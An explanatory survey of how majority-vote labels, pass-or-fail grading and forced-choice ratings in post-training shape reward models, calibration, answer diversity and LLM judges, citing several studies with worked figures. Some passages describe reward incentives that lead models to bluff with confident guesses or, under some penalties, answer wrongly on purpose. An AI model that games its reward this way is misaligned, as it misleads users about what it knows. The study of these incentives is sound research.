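A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, a stage called pretraining. If 60 of 100 writers take one side of a question, the text contains both sides in about those proportions. The model learns from all of it, much as a classifier can learn from annotators' separate answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining. Developers introduce forced labels later, in post-training, when they turn the text predictor into an assistant. People pick the better of two answers to the same request, or an automatic grader marks an answer right or wrong.

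### From pairwise choices to rewards

Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a number for its quality. They then train the language model to write answers that earn high rewards, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The usual way to turn choices into rewards is the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, it assumes that a person prefers A with probability

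P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Only the gap between the rewards matters. The gap equals ln(P / (1 − P)), so a 60–40 split implies a gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

The table shows the average cross-entropy loss for a pair on which 60 of 100 people prefer A:

| Reward gap | Probability of A | Loss, majority's choice only | Loss, all 100 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
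| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.01 | 2.01 |

The loss is lowest at the correct gap of 0.41 when the reward model trains on all the choices, but a larger gap always lowers the loss when it trains on only the majority's choice. In that case, the gaps grow without limit if the model can fit every recorded choice perfectly, as a classifier's scores do. Similar pairs with opposite majority choices can prevent this.

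### Ties and vote shares

The Bradley–Terry model does not allow ties, so developers have to drop or convert any judgment that two answers are equally good. One conversion counts a tie as half a choice for each answer. The share for A serves as a soft label, and the loss is lowest when P equals that share. If two of four annotators prefer A, one prefers B and one calls it a tie, the share is 2.5/4, or 62.5 percent, and the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.51. Dropping the tie would raise the share to 67 percent and the gap to 0.69.

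Four ties give a share of 50 percent and a gap of zero, but so do two people who strongly prefer A and two who strongly prefer B. With a single reward per answer, the model can't distinguish indifference from a population split. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, therefore trained reward models that give each answer an average reward and a variance. The difference between two rewards then follows a bell curve. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. If the average difference is zero, the spread of the curve determines what annotators should say:

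| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference for either | Significant preference for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 13% | 25% | 62% |

Training adjusts the averages and variances until these probabilities are close to the shares of annotators who gave each judgment.

### Why people prefer different answers

Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets whose builders had previously released only the combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between two scores as a preference. Excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference, annotators favored opposite answers on 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs.

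The most common cause was length, which contributed to 38 percent of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44 percent of those in HelpSteer2. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer had 356 words and the other had 53. Unclear requests contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements in each dataset. Factual errors and other defects in the answers contributed to 14 and 24 percent, perhaps because some annotators missed them or minded them less. The categories overlap, and the researchers agreed only moderately when they assigned causes independently. Still, most of these disagreements were not annotator errors that a majority vote would correct. Clearer requests might settle some, but people who like short answers would still disagree with people who like long ones.

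### The same comparisons with and without a vote

To measure what the vote does, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model on the same pairs, using either the majority's choice or every annotator's choice. They then tested the reward models on 500 other examples from each dataset. The table shows the average probability that the Bradley–Terry versions gave to the answer they ranked higher:

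| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, every choice | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, every choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |

This experiment isolates the effect of majority voting, which made the reward models more certain in every comparison. It is less clear whether they became too certain, because the researchers didn't measure calibration error. On MultiPref, the majority-trained version agreed with individual annotators 66 percent of the time, and the other version 65 percent. These figures suggest that the majority-trained version was too confident and the other about right, but they cover all the test pairs, not just the two groups in the table.

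Training on every choice instead of the majority choice did not help the reward models identify the pairs people disagreed on. When a small reward gap was taken as a sign of disagreement, the chance of ranking a disputed pair above an undisputed one on MultiPref was 0.46 with majority choices and 0.44 with every choice, both worse than guessing. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 0.48 and 0.49. Reward models that also predicted a variance reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, with about the same accuracy. A reward model that predicted the full distribution of HelpSteer2 scores reached 0.65. Training on every choice lowered confidence overall, but the reward models also needed a way to represent disagreement in order to identify disputed pairs.

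An older variance method, which ignored ties and the strength of preferences, scored only 0.55 and 0.57 and was much less accurate. Part of the gap may come from the information lost in a plain "A or B" choice. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forced choice, because the older method also treated the two rewards as independent and used a different loss.

### Narrower answers without distorted labels

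*Modular Pluralism* (2024) provides early evidence that preference training makes a language model's answers less varied. It compared models before and after such training on the MoralChoice dilemmas. The trained versions had lower entropy, which brought them closer to the expected answer on clear dilemmas but took them further from an even split on ambiguous ones. The researchers assumed the 50–50 target for ambiguous dilemmas rather than deriving it from human answers. They also didn't vary the labels, so the comparison can't show whether forced labels caused the change.

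Reinforcement learning can narrow a model's answers even if every reward is correct. Suppose that 60 percent of people prefer A and the reward gap is exactly 0.41. A language model that maximizes its average reward will always give A, because A earns 0.41 more each time. Developers often limit this by subtracting a penalty from the reward, equal to a number β times the KL divergence from the original model. The best strategy then multiplies the original odds of A by e^(gap/β). If the original model gave each answer half the time, the results are:

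| Penalty strength, β | Odds of A | Share of replies that give A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

Forced labels can make this worse by inflating the gap. With a gap of 2, the share at β = 1 would be 88 percent instead of 60. Even perfect vote shares wouldn't prevent the narrowing at β = 0.1. A model that gives the same reply every time isn't necessarily overconfident, since the reply could be that opinion is divided.

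To find out how much of the narrowing comes from the labels, researchers would have to train the same language model once with each kind of reward model and change nothing else. Zhang and colleagues tested only the reward models, so their experiment isolates how voting affects rewards but not how it affects the replies users see.

### Grades that reward guessing

For mathematics, programming and factual questions, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic check that scores a correct answer 1 and anything else 0. Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring encourages bluffing. A guess with a 5 percent chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. When they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

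Kalai and colleagues point out that most of the benchmarks developers compete on use pass-or-fail scoring, so a model that always guesses will outrank an otherwise identical one that expresses uncertainty. They want the existing benchmarks to stop penalizing uncertainty, because adding a few tests for false statements wouldn't change the incentive. The argument about incentives is sound, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing comes from grading. They also show that pretraining alone produces errors. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the pretrained model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

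Pass-or-fail rewards also treat ambiguous questions differently from the cross-entropy loss used to train classifiers. Suppose that 60 percent of people find a comment offensive and the grader checks each reply against one randomly chosen person. A model that always replies "offensive" earns 0.60 on average. A model that matches the public, replying "offensive" 60 percent of the time, earns only

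0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

Cross-entropy would lead a model to 60 percent with these same labels, but the pass-or-fail reward leads it to 100 percent. The reward therefore produces a one-sided answer even without a majority vote.

A simple change is to give partial credit for declining to answer. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.3, the model maximizes its expected score by answering only when its chance of being right is above 30 percent. This is Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of 0.7. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate credit for abstaining considerably reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

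*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) kept the reward at 0 or 1 but gave full marks to replies that expressed uncertainty. After training, the language model Qwen3-8B declined 55 percent of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and 28 percent of those in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22 to 40 percent on PopQA and from 49 to 61 percent on GPQA. The share of all questions it got right, counting those it declined, fell by less than 15 percent of its earlier value. A binary reward can therefore train a model to express uncertainty if such replies aren't graded as failures. But a model could earn full marks by declining every question, so this kind of reward needs something else to keep the model answering.

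### Paying for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a language model state its confidence, q, along with each answer. They set c to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and used the reward

c − (q − c)².

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If an answer has a 60 percent chance of being right, the model's average reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 if it claims certainty and 0.36 if it states 60 percent. In general, stating the true chance p gives an average reward of p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

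Some penalties for inaccurate confidence would give the model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that has a 20 percent chance of being right would earn −0.30 on average, even with a correctly stated confidence of 20 percent, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty can never exceed 1.

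The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table gives accuracy and calibration error against the reference answers, first for questions of this kind and then averaged over six other tests:

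| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other tests, accuracy | Other tests, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Pass-or-fail reward, with a separate program to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Pass-or-fail reward plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

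The pass-or-fail reward raised calibration error on the other tests but lowered it on HotpotQA, where accuracy rose more than stated confidence. After training with this reward, the model's accuracy and calibration error added up to about 100 percent in each case, as they would if it claimed near certainty every time. Before training, they added up to about 93 percent. Stated confidence therefore rose by about 7 points on both HotpotQA and the other tests, while accuracy on HotpotQA rose by 23 points. The reward did not score stated confidence, so these figures may be little evidence of how much doubt the model could have expressed with other training.

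On mathematics problems, training with the Brier score reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy. Adding a short round of training on written examples of uncertainty lowered the error further, to 0.08, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 51 to 44 percent.

Both rewards used the same right-or-wrong marks, so the experiment tests the effect of the scoring rule, not the labels. It is good evidence that binary marks don't have to make a model overconfident. But if the marks came from a large panel's majority vote, the best-scoring confidence on a question that divides people 60–40 would be close to 100 percent. A better scoring rule makes confidence match the marks, but it can't recover disagreement that the marks leave out.

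### Reasoning models and divided annotators

Developers used pass-or-fail rewards to train reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these models can predict how annotators will divide. It compared the DeepSeek-R1 family of reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same base models, at five sizes from 8 to 671 billion parameters. The models had to predict what share of annotators would choose a given label when marking hate speech, identifying emotions or picking the better of two chatbot answers.

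The table shows the average error in percentage points on posts and answers where at least a third of annotators had rejected the majority's label. It averages over the five datasets and all model sizes:

| Kind of model | Without examples | With five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, immediate answer | 26 | 24 |
| Chat model, step-by-step reasoning | 21 | 24 |
| Reasoning model | 25 | 26 |

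Ni and colleagues conclude that training with pass-or-fail rewards harms the prediction of disagreement. On items where the annotators' minority share was between a third and a half, the reasoning models won only 18 percent of the matched comparisons. The averages were closer than that win rate implies, and without examples the reasoning models did slightly better than chat models that answered immediately. All of the models did poorly. A program that always answered "50 percent" would have been off by at most 17 points, and ModernBERT, a much smaller language model trained on thousands of human vote shares, was off by 16 points on average.

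In 85 percent of the cases the researchers read closely, the reasoning model assumed that all annotators would apply the guidelines the same way, while the chat model considered their different backgrounds. Training on mathematics and code, where questions usually have one right answer, may encourage that assumption. But the reasoning and chat models also differed in their training data, and the smaller reasoning models learned by imitating the largest one's output. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of pass-or-fail grades, much less the effect of forced labels.

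### Model judges that must pick one answer

Developers increasingly use language models to judge other models' output. They usually choose a judge by checking how often its ratings match people's majority labels. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied cases where raters think more than one answer is reasonable. They compared the usual forced choice with a "response set", in which a rater marks every answer that could reasonably apply.

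Suppose half the raters think a comment is clearly toxic and half think it is clearly not. A forced choice gives a 50–50 split. It gives the same split if all the raters think both answers are reasonable and choose at random. If raters instead gave response sets, marking every answer they found reasonable, "toxic" would get 50 percent in the first case and 100 percent in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal the response sets unless the instructions specify what to do when several answers seem right, for instance by reserving a "maybe" option for that case.

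The difference can reverse a decision. Suppose that 40 percent of raters choose "toxic" when forced, and that 30 percent of the others also consider "toxic" a reasonable answer. The share who accept that label is then

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 58%.

A site that removes anything most people could reasonably call toxic would remove this comment, although its majority label is "not toxic".

In 11 rating tasks, the researchers had eight language models rate the same items in both formats, forced choice and response set, ten times each. When a model answered that a summary was not fluent, the chance that it would also have accepted the positive answer ranged from about 10 to 53 percent across models. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched people's forced choices best, and Mistral Small came seventh of eight. Mistral Small was best when judged against response sets, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions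 to allow or remove content were 30 percent less consistent with people's. In the final version of the study, which covers nine models, Guerdan and colleagues report that the usual method selected judges that performed up to 31 percent worse.

People in this study gave only forced choices, not response sets, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions about which other answers they would have accepted. Each model rated the same items both ways, so the models' ratings isolate the effect of the forced choice, but the size of the error in choosing a judge depends on those assumptions about people. The study also concerns evaluation, not training. Its proposed remedy, collecting both kinds of rating for only 100 items, worked almost as well as having response sets for all of them.

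Zhang and colleagues found that model judges comparing two answers also seldom detect that people disagree about them. With a widely used set of instructions, a judge picked a winner in 74 percent of the MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed and 73 percent of those on which they agreed. On disputed pairs where one answer complied with a request and the other refused, it chose the compliant answer 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent. Developers who use such a judge to select or train assistants may penalize a cautious policy that many people support.

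### Training on how people divide

The most direct remedy is to train a language model on how annotators split. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) does this for sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness, using texts with three to six annotators each. The model gives a label, a reason and a confidence between 50 and 100 percent. Part of its reward is 1 minus the absolute difference between its stated probability for a label and the share of annotators who chose that label. If 60 percent of annotators call a comment offensive and the model does too, this part of the reward is 1 at 60 percent confidence and 0.65 at 95 percent.

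This reward works only when the target is the annotators' vote share. Suppose 60 percent of annotators say yes. If the target were one random annotator's label, the average reward would be 0.52 for a confidence of 60 percent and 0.60 for a confidence of 100 percent, so training would push the model towards certainty. The Brier score, which uses the squared difference between confidence and target, doesn't have this problem, because its average penalty is lowest at 60 percent whether the target is the vote share or a single label. A project with only one label per item should therefore use the Brier score.

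Lu and colleagues report that their method matched human disagreement better, reduced overconfidence on borderline texts, and worked better on unfamiliar data, without harming task performance. But the method changes several things at once. Before reinforcement learning, the model learns from reasons that GPT-4o wrote after seeing both the majority label and the vote shares, so an improvement over ordinary training could come from those reasons as well as from the shares.

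Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a language model with one billion parameters on American opinion polls, using a simpler method, ordinary cross-entropy with soft labels. The dataset had 1,506 multiple-choice questions, and Jo used 70 percent of them for training. Jo measured how far probability would have to move along the answer scale to match the public's answers. On questions the model had not seen, training reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.13. Fitting a single temperature to the human answers, without any retraining, reduced it from 0.22 to 0.17, so more than half of the improvement could have come from flatter or sharper probabilities alone. Jo didn't train a comparison model on only the most popular answers, which would have shown how much the full distribution of answers contributed.

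Open-ended questions were harder. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books, each answered by 100 people. Training reduced the average distance between the model's answers and people's answers on new questions by 0.07, to 0.67, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. For about a fifth of these questions, the trained model still produced none of the answers that people had given.

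Learning the split on one subject helped with another only when the two were related, such as politics and trust in institutions. Jo also found, unexpectedly, that training on *Family Feud* answers made the model worse at creative tasks.
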